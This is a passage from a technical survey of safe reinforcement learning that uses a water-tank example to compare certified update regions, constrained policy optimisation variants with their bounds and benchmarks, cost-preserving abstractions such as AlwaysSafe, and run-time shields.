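Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues designed their framework for models that learn from labelled examples, such as image classifiers. They call the region a locally invariant domain, which is a connected set of parameters that contains the current ones and where the expected value of some measure of error is always below a limit. Restricting updates to this region keeps that expected value below the limit, whatever the new data are.

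An expected error has to be estimated from samples, which adds a margin. If the measure is accuracy, N samples and a failure probability of β require a margin of

√( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, this is about 0.039. To guarantee 90% accuracy, the worst network in the box must therefore reach 93.9% on the samples. These samples must be separate from those used to choose the box, or the accuracy estimate will be too high.

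When the policy changes, such an average has the same weakness as the losses of a latent model. SafeAdapt instead requires the policy to choose a safe action in every safety-critical state, so it also needs no sampling margin.

The program computes a box for each task in a series and keeps the parameters inside all of the boxes, so their overlap can only shrink as tasks accumulate. If the engineers have kept some data from the old tasks, the program can instead compute a new box around the current parameters, as in the tank example. In tests with handwritten digits, keeping old data greatly improved accuracy in the hardest setting.

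*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) introduced InterContiNet, an earlier method that starts with wide parameter ranges and shrinks them until accuracy is acceptable. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that these ranges tended to collapse, leaving little room to learn new tasks. Training on two digit tasks took 70 seconds with InterContiNet, 43 seconds with their method and 16 seconds without any guarantee. Computing the box took 13 of the 43 seconds.

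They also applied the method to hate-speech classifiers that use the outputs of large language models. The box covered only a final linear layer, while the language models stayed fixed. The guaranteed accuracy on the original data was well above a trivial level, and accuracy on new data sometimes fell slightly. This setup avoids the loose bounds found in deep networks because the interval arithmetic passes through only one layer.

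### Extending the method to continuous states

A continuous version needs labels that are valid for whole cells, and the state-action pairs that survive the deletion procedure can supply these labels. On the tank's 2-metre grid, only the "very low" and "very high" cells are safety-critical, so the program can skip the other three.

It also needs bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every state in a cell and every parameter setting in the box. Suppose the tank policy scores filling as θ − x and draining as 0, and fills only if the first score is higher. In the "very high" cell, x is between 8 and 10. If the box runs from θ_L to θ_U, the score for filling is between θ_L − 10 and θ_U − 8. The policy is guaranteed not to fill in that cell only if θ_U is at most 8. The same calculation for the "very low" cell gives a lower limit of 2 for θ_L. The grid check found the same limits earlier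 for individual thresholds.

In a larger network, uncertainty in the weights and uncertainty in the inputs multiply. With a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, an input of 9 gives a result between 8.1 and 9.9. If the input ranges from 8 to 10, the result is between 7.2 and 11, a range more than twice as wide. Smaller cells therefore leave more room for parameter changes but require more checks.

Methods for the joint calculation already exist. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) gives a rule for passing ranges of inputs and parameters through a layer together. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) describes an alternative that uses linear functions as bounds, which are usually tighter but take longer to compute. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues divided continuous states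 into cells and used such bounds to prove lower limits on the probability of reaching a goal safely. They applied the calculation to uncertain weights in a network that predicts the system's behaviour, whereas SafeAdapt would need to apply it to the policy.

The problem also becomes finite if the network takes only the current cell as input, as in the work of Jin and colleagues. There is then one possible input per cell, so SafeAdapt's existing calculation applies without bounds over the states.

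Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli have since tested a related method, CertAlign, on Frozen Lake and on Lunar Lander, which has continuous states (*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*). It restricts updates to parameters for which the policy provably retains its behaviour on the old task. Of the methods they compared, only CertAlign preserved that behaviour both provably and in tests, and it could still learn something new.

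## Constrained policy optimisation and limits on expected cost

REVEL and SafeAdapt both need advance knowledge of which actions are dangerous. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) needs only a cost signal, which it uses to estimate the expected cost and keep it under the limit d. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) introduced the algorithm, which was the first general method for constrained problems to guarantee that every policy during training would nearly satisfy the constraints. Newer algorithms often do better on benchmarks, but many still build on CPO's update.

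### The CPO update

CPO has to judge a new policy π′ before running it, using data from the old policy π. It relies on the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the extra future cost to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then returns to the old policy. The estimate is

estimated cost of π′ = C(π) + (average of A_C(s, a)) / (1 − γ)

where the states come from the old policy's runs and the actions from the new policy. A reward advantage works the same way. Each update then solves

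maximise the average reward advantage, subject to estimated cost ≤ d and average KL(π′, π) ≤ δ

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is 0 if they are identical. The policies within the limit δ form the trust region. With δ = 0.01, an even choice between two actions can shift to about 57–43 if it shifts equally in every state. But the limit applies to an average over visited states, unlike the ratio limit in *Deep SPI*, which holds in each state. A policy could therefore go from an even choice to always filling the tank in states that make up 1.4% of its visits, if it changed nowhere else.

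Solving this problem exactly for a large neural network takes too much computation. CPO replaces the two advantage terms with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. For a parameter change Δθ, the problem becomes

maximise g·Δθ, subject to c + b·Δθ ≤ 0 and ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ δ

Here g is the gradient of the reward and b the gradient of the cost. The number c is the current cost minus the limit, and the matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. With a single constraint, a formula gives the solution directly. CPO then uses a backtracking line search, which shortens the step until the cost estimated from the sampled data is within the limit.

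Sometimes the cost is so far above the limit that no step inside the trust region can bring it back. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the largest permitted step that reduces the cost:

Δθ = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

### How far the cost can exceed the limit

The estimate assumes that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting error by 2γε/(1 − γ)² times the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities. That difference is at most √(δ/2) inside the trust region, which gives

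expected cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

The symbols are:

- d, the cost limit
- δ, the limit on the average KL divergence
- γ, the discount factor
- ε, the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any single state

The table gives the excess for δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. For comparison, it also shows the highest discounted cost any policy could have if each step costs at most 1.

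| Discount factor γ | Possible excess over the limit | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.27 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 5.4 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 140 | 100 |

At γ = 0.99 the bound is useless, because it allows more cost than a policy would incur by violating the constraint at every step. With ε still at 0.1, keeping the excess to 0.01 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and the policy would hardly change. Achiam and colleagues derived a stricter update that guarantees compliance, but chose the trust region because the stricter update takes very small steps when the discount factor is close to 1. The bound also assumes exact advantages and costs. Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that it leaves out the error from estimating them.

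### What an expected-cost limit permits in the tank

The tank could overflow even if CPO kept the expected cost exactly at its limit. Suppose the threshold θ is 8.75 metres and the disturbance is uniformly distributed. When the water is just below the threshold, the agent fills the tank, which overflows if the disturbance is above 0.25 metres. This has a probability of 1/12. The probability falls to 1/30 when the water is at 8.72 metres and to zero at 8.7 metres. A state-wise check rejects this policy because an overflow is possible.

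The agent rarely fills from the dangerous 5-centimetre strip, so the tank overflows about once in 960 steps, or 0.1 times per 100-step episode. For a threshold w metres above 8.7, the long-run rate is w²/2.4 overflows per step, which is half the upper bound given earlier because the agent fills on only half of all steps. θ = 8.75 therefore satisfies a limit of 0.2 overflows per episode. Common benchmarks allow a cost of 25 in an episode of up to 1,000 steps. The same limit in the tank would allow thresholds up to 8.94 metres, at which one step in forty ends in an overflow.

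CPO's guarantee does not rule out overflows even if an operator sets d to 0. Since costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero would mean that the probability of an overflow is also zero, but the guarantee always adds the excess term to d. Like the method in *Deep SPI*, CPO needs a policy with some randomness, and such a policy will sometimes fill a nearly full tank.

### Errors from samples, straight lines and learned estimates

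A batch of experience may contain no violations even if the policy is unsafe. At θ = 8.71, a batch of 100 episodes would contain no overflows about two-thirds of the time. The estimated cost would then be 0, and the data would provide no evidence that a higher threshold is more dangerous.

Linearisation adds a second error. At θ = 8.73, the expected cost is 0.04 overflows per episode and rises by 2.5 per metre. With a limit of 0.2, the linear approximation allows a step of 0.065 metres, to θ = 8.795, but the cost curve bends upwards and the actual cost there is 0.38. The line search doesn't use the linear approximation, so it can detect this error, but only if the old policy has sometimes filled at the levels where the new one would.

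The third error comes from the advantages. Programs usually calculate them with another neural network that predicts future cost, and this network has little data about states the old policy rarely visits.

If such errors raise the threshold to 9.0 metres, the cost rises to 3.75 overflows per episode. With a trust region that limits each step to 0.05 metres, CPO needs four recovery steps to reach 8.8 metres, the first point from which it predicts a return to within the limit. It has to run each intermediate policy to collect new data, so the tank keeps overflowing during the recovery.

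Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety margin. In most of their experiments, they increased the cost by a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, which gave the agent a warning before a violation. In their tests, this almost entirely compensated for CPO's approximation errors, and CPO came close to meeting the cost limit even without it.

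### Why engineers still use it

CPO doesn't need a model of the system, a grid or a safe policy to start from. Achiam and colleagues applied it to simulated robots, including a humanoid with 102 state variables. Splitting the range of each variable in two would produce a grid of about 5 × 10³⁰ cells. In one task, the robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside an area narrower than the circle. In the other, they collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO kept the constrained cost near its limit in every environment, and almost exactly at the limit in the simplest ones.

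A common alternative, the Lagrangian method, subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts the multiplier λ after each batch:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C − d))

This adjustment can lag behind the policy. In one test, a four-legged robot stayed within the cost limit until it learned to run, and its cost then rose faster than λ. Starting with λ = 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit but could greatly reduce their reward. Fixed penalties were also hard to set. For the four-legged robot, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, while a weight of 5 prevented it from learning the task. CPO avoids this tuning by calculating a new multiplier at every update.

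The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CPO as more mathematically structured than PPO with a Lagrangian penalty but harder to implement. *CAPSULE* (2026) lists approximation bias, sampling noise and the computation needed to estimate H as weaknesses of CPO.

### Newer variants and their benchmark results

Projection-based CPO (PCPO) first takes a step that improves the reward, then moves the result to the nearest policy that meets the limit. C-TRPO, from *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), changes the measure of distance between policies so that every trust region contains only safe policies. It needs no more computation than CPO.

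*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) returns to the Lagrangian method and adds a correction only when the cost exceeds its limit. It bases the correction on the shortest step back to the limit, which is the excess cost divided by the size of the cost's gradient. At θ = 8.85, for example, the tank's cost is 0.94 and rises by 12.5 per metre, so with a limit of 0.2 the shortest step is 0.74/12.5, or about 0.06 metres. CSPO doesn't need H, and it aims to correct only a fraction of the excess at a time because the estimates are noisy.

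Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 algorithms on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robots, using a cost limit of 25. The table shows return and cost near the end of training for four algorithms on seven of the tasks.

| Task | CPO | PPO with Lagrangian | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,043 / 18.0 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,213 / 18.3 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 5,451 / 15.9 | 6,497 / 18.0 |
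| Hopper | 1,639 / 28.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| CarButton | 0.85 / 33.3 | 0.52 / 25.8 | 0.65 / 34.8 | 0.70 / 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 26.7 / 27.4 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| PointButton | 7.0 / 25.0 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 6.5 / 28.9 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 22.6 / 26.9 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

CPO ended above the cost limit on four of these tasks, and C-TRPO on three. In theory, C-TRPO's trust regions contain only safe policies, but this guarantee requires the true expected cost, which an implementation can only estimate.

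CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks, but each result comes from only five runs. Belouadah and colleagues also chose different correction strengths for the running and navigation tasks. CSPO didn't always earn the highest reward. On HalfCheetah, which isn't in the table, C-TRPO earned 2,749 and CSPO earned 2,008 at about the same cost. All 12 algorithms control average cost, so a run that meets the limit can still include about 25 unsafe steps per episode.

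### Limiting the probability of a high cost

Tangri and Calliess extend CPO to a different requirement, that an episode's total cost should exceed a limit ℓ with a probability of at most, say, 2%. Their algorithm, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Pr(cost ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

For the right-hand side to be 2% or less, the mean has to be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit. If costs were normally distributed, about 2 would be enough, but Tangri and Calliess found that assuming a normal distribution underestimated the actual risk by a factor of up to two million. Canary also avoids estimating the probability of a rare event directly, since it calculates the mean and standard deviation from the costs of all episodes, including those that stay below the limit.

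In their tests, they gave CPO a cost of 1 for each episode that exceeded ℓ and 0 for the others. Each result is an average over the second half of training in 30 runs.

| Task | Violations, CPO | Violations, Canary | Reward, CPO | Reward, Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running on a limited battery | 3.0% | 0.2% | 203 | 81 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | 6.0% | 1.1% | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| Crossing an icy lake | 4.1% | 1.6% | 0.96 | 0.67 |

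Of the five algorithms tested, only Canary kept its average violation rate below 2% on all three tasks in most runs. It earned 30% to 60% less reward than CPO on two tasks and 67% less on the third. Much of this shortfall is due to the large margin. On the hazard task, a version of CPO that limits the average cost of the worst episodes met the 2% limit in as many runs as Canary and earned a reward of 6.4.

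### Limiting the worst step of an episode

State-wise constrained policy optimisation (SCPO) controls the highest cost of any single step. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn this maximum into a sum, so that the mathematics behind CPO still applies. The program stores the highest cost so far, M, as part of the state and records only increases:

D = max(C − M, 0)

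If the costs in an episode are 0, 2, 1 and 5, the increases over the highest cost so far are 0, 2, 0 and 3, and their sum is 5, the highest cost in the episode. SCPO limits the expected value of this sum. If each overflow costs 1, the highest cost is 1 in episodes where the tank overflows and 0 in the rest, so its expected value is the probability of at least one overflow.

SCPO includes the worst-case error in its constraint from the start:

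expected maximum + estimated change + 2(H + 1) ε √(δ/2) ≤ w

In this formula, H is the episode length, w is the limit, and ε is the counterpart, for the increases D, of CPO's ε. With H = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 1.43. No policy could meet a limit on a probability with a margin greater than 1, so the policy could change only in much smaller steps. In practice, SCPO has a recovery step like CPO's, and when the constraint is already violated, its line search can accept an update that reduces the expected cost even if the cost stays above the limit.

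The researchers set the cost limit to zero and tested SCPO on robots that had to avoid hazards or pillars. SCPO's cost fell to nearly zero after training, while the costs of CPO and the other methods stayed higher. SCPO used about as much computing time as CPO. On the humanoid task, it had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several other methods, because it took longer routes around the hazards.

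SCPO's guarantee still applies to an average over episodes, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that violations remain possible after deployment. They also state that no method can guarantee strict state-wise safety during training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. The symbolic methods in earlier sections get that knowledge from a model.

A successor, ASCPO, also takes the spread of the highest cost into account. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, require

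E + kV ≤ w

where E and V are the mean and variance of the highest cost in an episode. The highest cost then stays at or below w with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy can have. This follows from Cantelli's inequality. If ψ is 0.01, a guarantee of 99% needs k ≈ 100, and kV is then at least 1. The limit therefore has to be at least 1 above the mean, or about ten standard deviations. An engineer must also know a positive value for ψ in advance, which is hard to justify for a system that could have a perfectly predictable policy.

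*Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes another successor, S-3PO, which adds a safety filter during training. The filter replaces unsafe actions, and a simulator calculates how much worse the original action would have been. The algorithm treats this difference as an "imaginary" cost and applies SCPO's constraint to it. If the tank agent tries to fill at 9.5 metres, for instance, the filter drains the tank instead, but the policy still receives a cost for its choice. The aim is a policy that no longer needs the filter after training. The method assumes that the simulator matches the real system exactly.

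### Keeping only what affects the cost

In *AlwaysSafe*, Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021) combine an expected-cost limit with a symbolic abstraction. Their agent learns on the real system and must stay within this limit in every episode. They observe that most of a state's description often affects only the reward. In the tank, suppose electricity prices affect the cost of pumping but not the water level. An engineer can then write a complete model of the overflow risk without knowing anything about prices.

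The abstraction may merge two concrete states s₁ and s₂ only if, for every action a and every symbolic state z′,

C(s₁, a) = C(s₂, a) and Pr(z′ | s₁, a) = Pr(z′ | s₂, a)

This condition is bisimilarity with costs in place of labels. When it holds, an abstract policy that satisfies the cost limit in the abstract model has exactly the same expected cost in the real system, so it satisfies the limit there too. In his thesis, *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Simão (2023) proves that an abstraction meets the condition if it keeps every variable that affects the cost, directly or through other variables.

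The condition is easier to meet when an abstraction removes whole variables than when it divides a continuous one. The tank's 2-metre cells violate it because the chance of moving from one cell to the next depends on the exact level within the cell. AlwaysSafe also needs a finite number of concrete states, so the tank's level would have to change in whole units.

### One linear programme, two policies

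AlwaysSafe knows the abstract model but has to learn the rewards and the full transition probabilities. Before an episode, it solves a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear. The main variables y_t(s, a) are the probabilities that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a. Adding them up within each symbolic state gives u_t(z, a). The programme is

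maximise Σ y_t(s, a) (R̂(s, a) + e(s, a)), subject to Σ u_t(z, a) C(z, a) ≤ d

R̂ is the estimated reward, and e is an exploration bonus that is larger for actions the agent has tried less often. Further constraints require u to follow the known abstract transition probabilities and y to follow some set of probabilities within the ranges that the data support.

The solution gives two policies. Dividing each u_t(z, a) by its total over all actions gives the abstract policy, which depends only on the symbolic state and the step and always meets the limit. Dividing y in the same way gives the concrete policy, which can use every variable but may exceed the limit because the programme chooses the most favourable transition probabilities within the ranges.

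An example from the thesis has two situations, which occur with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A risky action has a cost of 1 in both. Only the risky action earns a reward of 1 in the common situation, and only the safe action does in the rare one. The limit on expected cost is 0.1. The best policy always acts safely in the rare situation and takes the risky action in one-ninth of the common cases. The abstract policy cannot distinguish the situations, so it takes the risky action 10% of the time in both.

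Now suppose the agent knows only that the probability of the common situation is between 0.85 and 0.95. The linear programme uses 0.85, and the resulting policy takes the risk too often. AlwaysSafe detects this with a second linear programme that finds the highest expected cost within the range. It then lowers the cost limit in the first programme and repeats the process until the concrete policy is safe throughout the range. If that fails, it uses the abstract policy and collects more data.

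| Policy | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy with full knowledge | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Abstract policy | 0.100 | 0.180 |
| Concrete policy, assuming 0.85 | 0.106 | 0.206 |
| Concrete policy with a lower limit | 0.095 | 0.195 |

As the range narrows, the last policy approaches the best one. Simão proves that, if the true probabilities lie within the ranges with probability 1 − δ, AlwaysSafe keeps every policy's expected cost within the limit with at least that probability. (This δ is unrelated to CPO's trust region.) "Always safe" refers to the average cost over episodes, and in this example the agent still incurs a cost in about one episode out of ten.

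### Results and the price in reward

In Simão's tests on five small tasks, with 100 runs of each, AlwaysSafe stayed within the expected-cost limit throughout training. OptCMDP, an earlier algorithm that also learns the cost and all transition probabilities from data, exceeded the limit in early episodes, and for hundreds of episodes on a task where the agent walks along a cliff.

AlwaysSafe also lost less reward than OptCMDP on the cliff task, because the cost kept the agent away from falls that would have reduced its reward. But both position variables affected the cost there, so the abstraction removed nothing and AlwaysSafe started with all the movement rules, which probably explains much of its advantage. The experiments also used narrower ranges than the theorem requires, so the proof does not cover the concrete policies in these tests, though the abstract policy doesn't depend on the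 ranges.

On the task with two situations, always using the abstract policy loses 0.02 per episode, or 200 over 10,000 episodes. Simão varied how far the program could lower the limit before it switched to the abstract policy, and the total loss ranged from 12.5 to 200.8. Lowering the limit as far as necessary worked well on this task, but on a task with three states an intermediate setting was better, because very low limits made the early concrete policies too cautious. Simão leaves open how to choose the setting in advance.

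The loss in performance was greatest in a task where a taxi must never run out of fuel. The cost limit was 0, so the program could not lower it further and had to use the abstract policy, which depends on the taxi's position and fuel but not on where the passenger is or wants to go. The taxi never ran out of fuel, but it never learned to do the job well. The deletion procedure described earlier would avoid this loss because it lists every safe action for each position and fuel level, and a policy that also takes the passenger's location into account can choose freely among them.

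## Shields that correct actions at run time

A shield checks each action the agent chooses and allows it only if that state-action pair survived the deletion procedure. On the tank's 2-metre grid, for example, it permits only draining when the level is 8 metres or higher. If the model is right, the earlier proof guarantees that the tank stays within its limits whatever policy the agent has learned. A limit on expected cost would still permit some overflows, and a check on finished candidate policies would come too late to prevent overflows during training.

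### From a specification to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues compute shields for rules that involve time as well as the current state. Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The water level doesn't show when the valve last moved, so the shield must also track the time since then.

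The computation has four steps:

1. Turn the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state with each observation and action. One state marks a violation.
2. Write a second automaton, the abstraction, that allows every sequence of water levels the real tank could produce.
3. Combine the two into a game. In each turn, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and the controller picks an action. The environment wins if it can force a violation.
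4. Find the states from which the controller can always avoid losing. Permit an action only if every possible result is one of those states.

The last step applies the deletion procedure to pairs of automaton states instead of cells. The game for the hot-water tank has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds and can add 6 litres, which would bring a tank at 93 litres to 99 but one at 94 to the forbidden 100. The agent's task is to save energy, but the shield can be built without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

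Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation, whatever the agent did next. Any unnecessary caution therefore comes from the abstraction, and the safety proof depends on it too. If the inflow ever reached 3 litres per second, the controller would win the game by definition, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

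### Before or after the agent

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Pranger and Könighofer implement this as an action mask, a yes-or-no value for each action that a version of PPO reads at every step. The learned mask in NSAM works the same way.

A post-posed shield checks each action the agent chooses, passing on safe ones and replacing unsafe ones. It therefore also works with a finished policy that cannot take a list of safe actions as input. The agent can also rank several actions, in which case the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. In one test by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot had to visit two regions while avoiding a moving opponent. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the best route. Across all their tests, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and on the hot-water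 tank they learned considerably faster.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared masking with two post-posed methods: replacing an unsafe action with any safe one, and projecting it onto the nearest safe one. All three kept a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor safe. Replacement earned the most reward on average across five learning algorithms, but two tasks are too few to rank the methods in general.

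### What training learns from a blocked action

With a mask, the network still gives every action a score l, but only permitted actions receive a probability:

π(a) = exp(l_a) / Σ exp(l_i), summed over permitted actions i

Training then computes the gradient from these adjusted probabilities, as *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes. The gradient remains valid, as *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) also notes, but the score of a blocked action has no effect on it. In the tank at 9 metres, draining is the only permitted action, so its probability is 1 whatever the scores are. That state contributes nothing to the gradient, so the network can continue to score filling above draining there.

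Algorithms that learn the value of each action need a related adjustment. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) estimates the value of the next state using only permitted actions. Otherwise, a state could look valuable because of an action the shield would block.

Alshiekh and colleagues offer two ways to score an action that a post-posed shield replaces. The training program can penalize the action or assign it the reward that followed the replacement. With the second option, filling and draining receive the same reward at 9 metres, because the shield drains the tank either way. Raising the threshold θ above 8 therefore changes neither the reward nor the average level, which stays at 8 metres. If one large gradient step takes θ from 7.9 to 9.2, later steps will not move it back.

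A penalty for interventions moves θ back. At θ = 9.2, the shield intervenes in almost half of all steps, and the interventions stop only when θ falls to 8. Krasowski and colleagues found that such a penalty improved training. The penalty still doesn't guarantee a safe policy, so with either option the shield has to stay on after training.

Projection has a similar problem when actions are continuous. Suppose the level is 9.5 metres and the pump can safely add at most 0.2. Proposals to add 0.3 and 1.5 metres both become 0.2 and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and compare its effects in two designs:

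- **The shield is part of the environment.** The agent "learns an unsafe policy that acts in a safeguarded environment". A second network, which predicts the return, has to discover from data that the two proposals have the same result.
- **The shield is part of the policy.** The program computes the gradient through the projection. In the tank, this gradient is exactly zero for every proposal above 0.2.

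Under mild assumptions, both designs have the same best achievable return. Aliasing harmed the second design more in the experiments, but with suitable penalties that design could match or outperform the first.

### A safe policy and a safe agent with a shield

A shield guarantees that the agent and shield together behave safely, but the policy itself can become unsafe. An update check guarantees that the policy is safe. The table compares the two methods for the tank, using whole 2-metre cells for both.

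| Threshold in the policy | Highest level after filling, with shield | Without shield | Update check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 | accepts |
| 8.5 | 9.3 | 9.8 | rejects, wrongly |
| 9.2 | 9.3 | 10.5 | rejects |

With θ = 9.2, the shielded tank behaves exactly as it would with θ = 8. But the policy still contains the 9.2, so the tank can overflow if an engineer removes the shield or copies the policy to a controller without one. Engineers can't detect this risk from the shielded tank's performance figures, which are the same for every threshold of 8 or higher.

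Engineers can detect this hidden loss by counting interventions, since a rising count shows that the policy relies more on the shield. They can also run an update check on the policy before removing the shield. If the shield will stay in place, an unsafe policy behind it may be acceptable. REVEL also keeps its shield and accepts such a policy, but it updates the shield during training.

During training, one shield covers every later update, whereas an accepted policy needs a new check after each one.

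### Shielding only where the policy may fail

For the tank, a shield only has to look up the current cell in a table. More complicated rules can take much longer to evaluate. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,000 logical formulas for a shield that keeps a simulated agent from colliding with obstacles. Running it at every step made the agent 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

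They could not simply leave it out. They had trained more than 250 agents on the task, and the best five had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe decisions in all five. Their solution is to verify the policy first and use the shield only where the proof fails:

1. Split the input space into regions and use sampling to estimate which are safe.
2. Run an exact verifier on the apparently safe regions and reclassify any that fail.
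3. Merge the unsafe regions into larger groups, because checking about 60,000 of them at every step would itself be slow. A group may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
4. Describe the groups with a logical formula and simplify it.
5. Run the shield only when the current input is in one of the groups.

In the tank with θ = 9.2, the policy already chooses a safe action below 8.7 metres and at 9.2 metres or above. A shield with exact boundaries would intervene only between those levels, in about a quarter of all steps.

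| Task | Steps with shield active | Slowdown, full shield | Slowdown, guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40 times | 13–22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

On Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the exact verifier to save time, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic. They also left out the fourth step in these tests because the formula was slightly slower than the list of regions.

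The safe regions hold for only one policy, so updating the policy invalidates them. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on Particle World. The method therefore suits a finished policy better than one that is still learning.

### When blocking every risk is too strict

On the 2-metre grid, the shield keeps the tank's average level at 8 metres, although 8.7 would be safe. Finer cells or better-placed cell edges remove this 0.7-metre gap, as they did in the earlier grid check.

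Finer cells don't help if every useful action has a tiny probability of causing a failure. A worst-case shield then blocks almost everything, so researchers have developed shields that permit some risk. The common versions compare each action's risk with a limit or with the risk of the safest available action. That isn't enough to limit the total risk, because a shield with a 10% limit can permit an action with a 6% risk of failure now and another later, which together exceed the limit.

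*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield cannot always enforce a limit on the probability of failure without interfering with policies that meet the limit. In one example, a coin toss puts the agent in room A or room B, and in each room it can choose between a harmless action and one that always causes failure. The limit on the probability of failure is 50%. A policy that takes the bad action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the agent is in room A, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in room B. The shield must therefore either permit the bad action in both rooms, which allows the policy that always fails, or block it in at least one room, which interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

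Therefore, no shield of this kind can both guarantee a probabilistic limit and leave every safe policy unchanged, unless the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues propose a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst about the paths not taken, and an optimistic one, which assumes the best and doesn't guarantee the limit. In their tests, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as a worst-case shield, while the optimistic one blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

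A shield can also be built from recorded behaviour by adding one choice at a time, as long as the result is still safe. The shield may change between episodes but not during one. Suppose the agent lands in either room A or room B, and each room has a bad action. A shield that changed during an episode could approve the bad action in whichever room the agent landed in. Each approval would be safe on its own, but the agent would fail every time.

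### Robust shielding with a violation budget

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making the agent commit to its future risks in advance. The method also allows for transition probabilities that aren't known exactly. It samples transitions in a finite abstraction that keeps only the safety-relevant part of the state, and uses the samples to compute a range for each probability. It then treats the system as a game against an adversary that chooses the worst probabilities within those ranges.

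For each abstract state, the program computes β, an upper bound on the probability of a violation if the agent acts as safely as possible from there. The episode starts with a violation budget p, the permitted probability of failure. At every step, the agent chooses its action probabilities and sets a budget for each possible next state. The shield enforces two conditions:

- No state's budget may be lower than its β.
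- The average of the next budgets, under the worst probabilities in the ranges, may not exceed the current budget.

Suppose the tank has a risk budget of 2%. Filling it leads to a risky state with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and otherwise to a harmless one. If β is 5% in the risky state, filling uses at most 0.2 × 5% = 1%, so the shield permits it and the agent can save the rest for later. If β is 15%, filling uses up to 3%, which exceeds the budget, so the agent may fill with a probability of at most two-thirds, assuming draining carries no risk.

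In the two-room example, the agent has to divide its 50% risk budget before the coin toss. It could allow a 100% risk in room A and none in room B. The ordinary shield had no information about this division, so the new result doesn't contradict the impossibility proof.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield permits meets the limit, provided that the true probabilities lie within the ranges. They also prove that the shield costs little reward. For every policy that is safe throughout the ranges, the shield permits one whose return is lower by at most 2Bε, where

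ε = e / (e + p − β₀)

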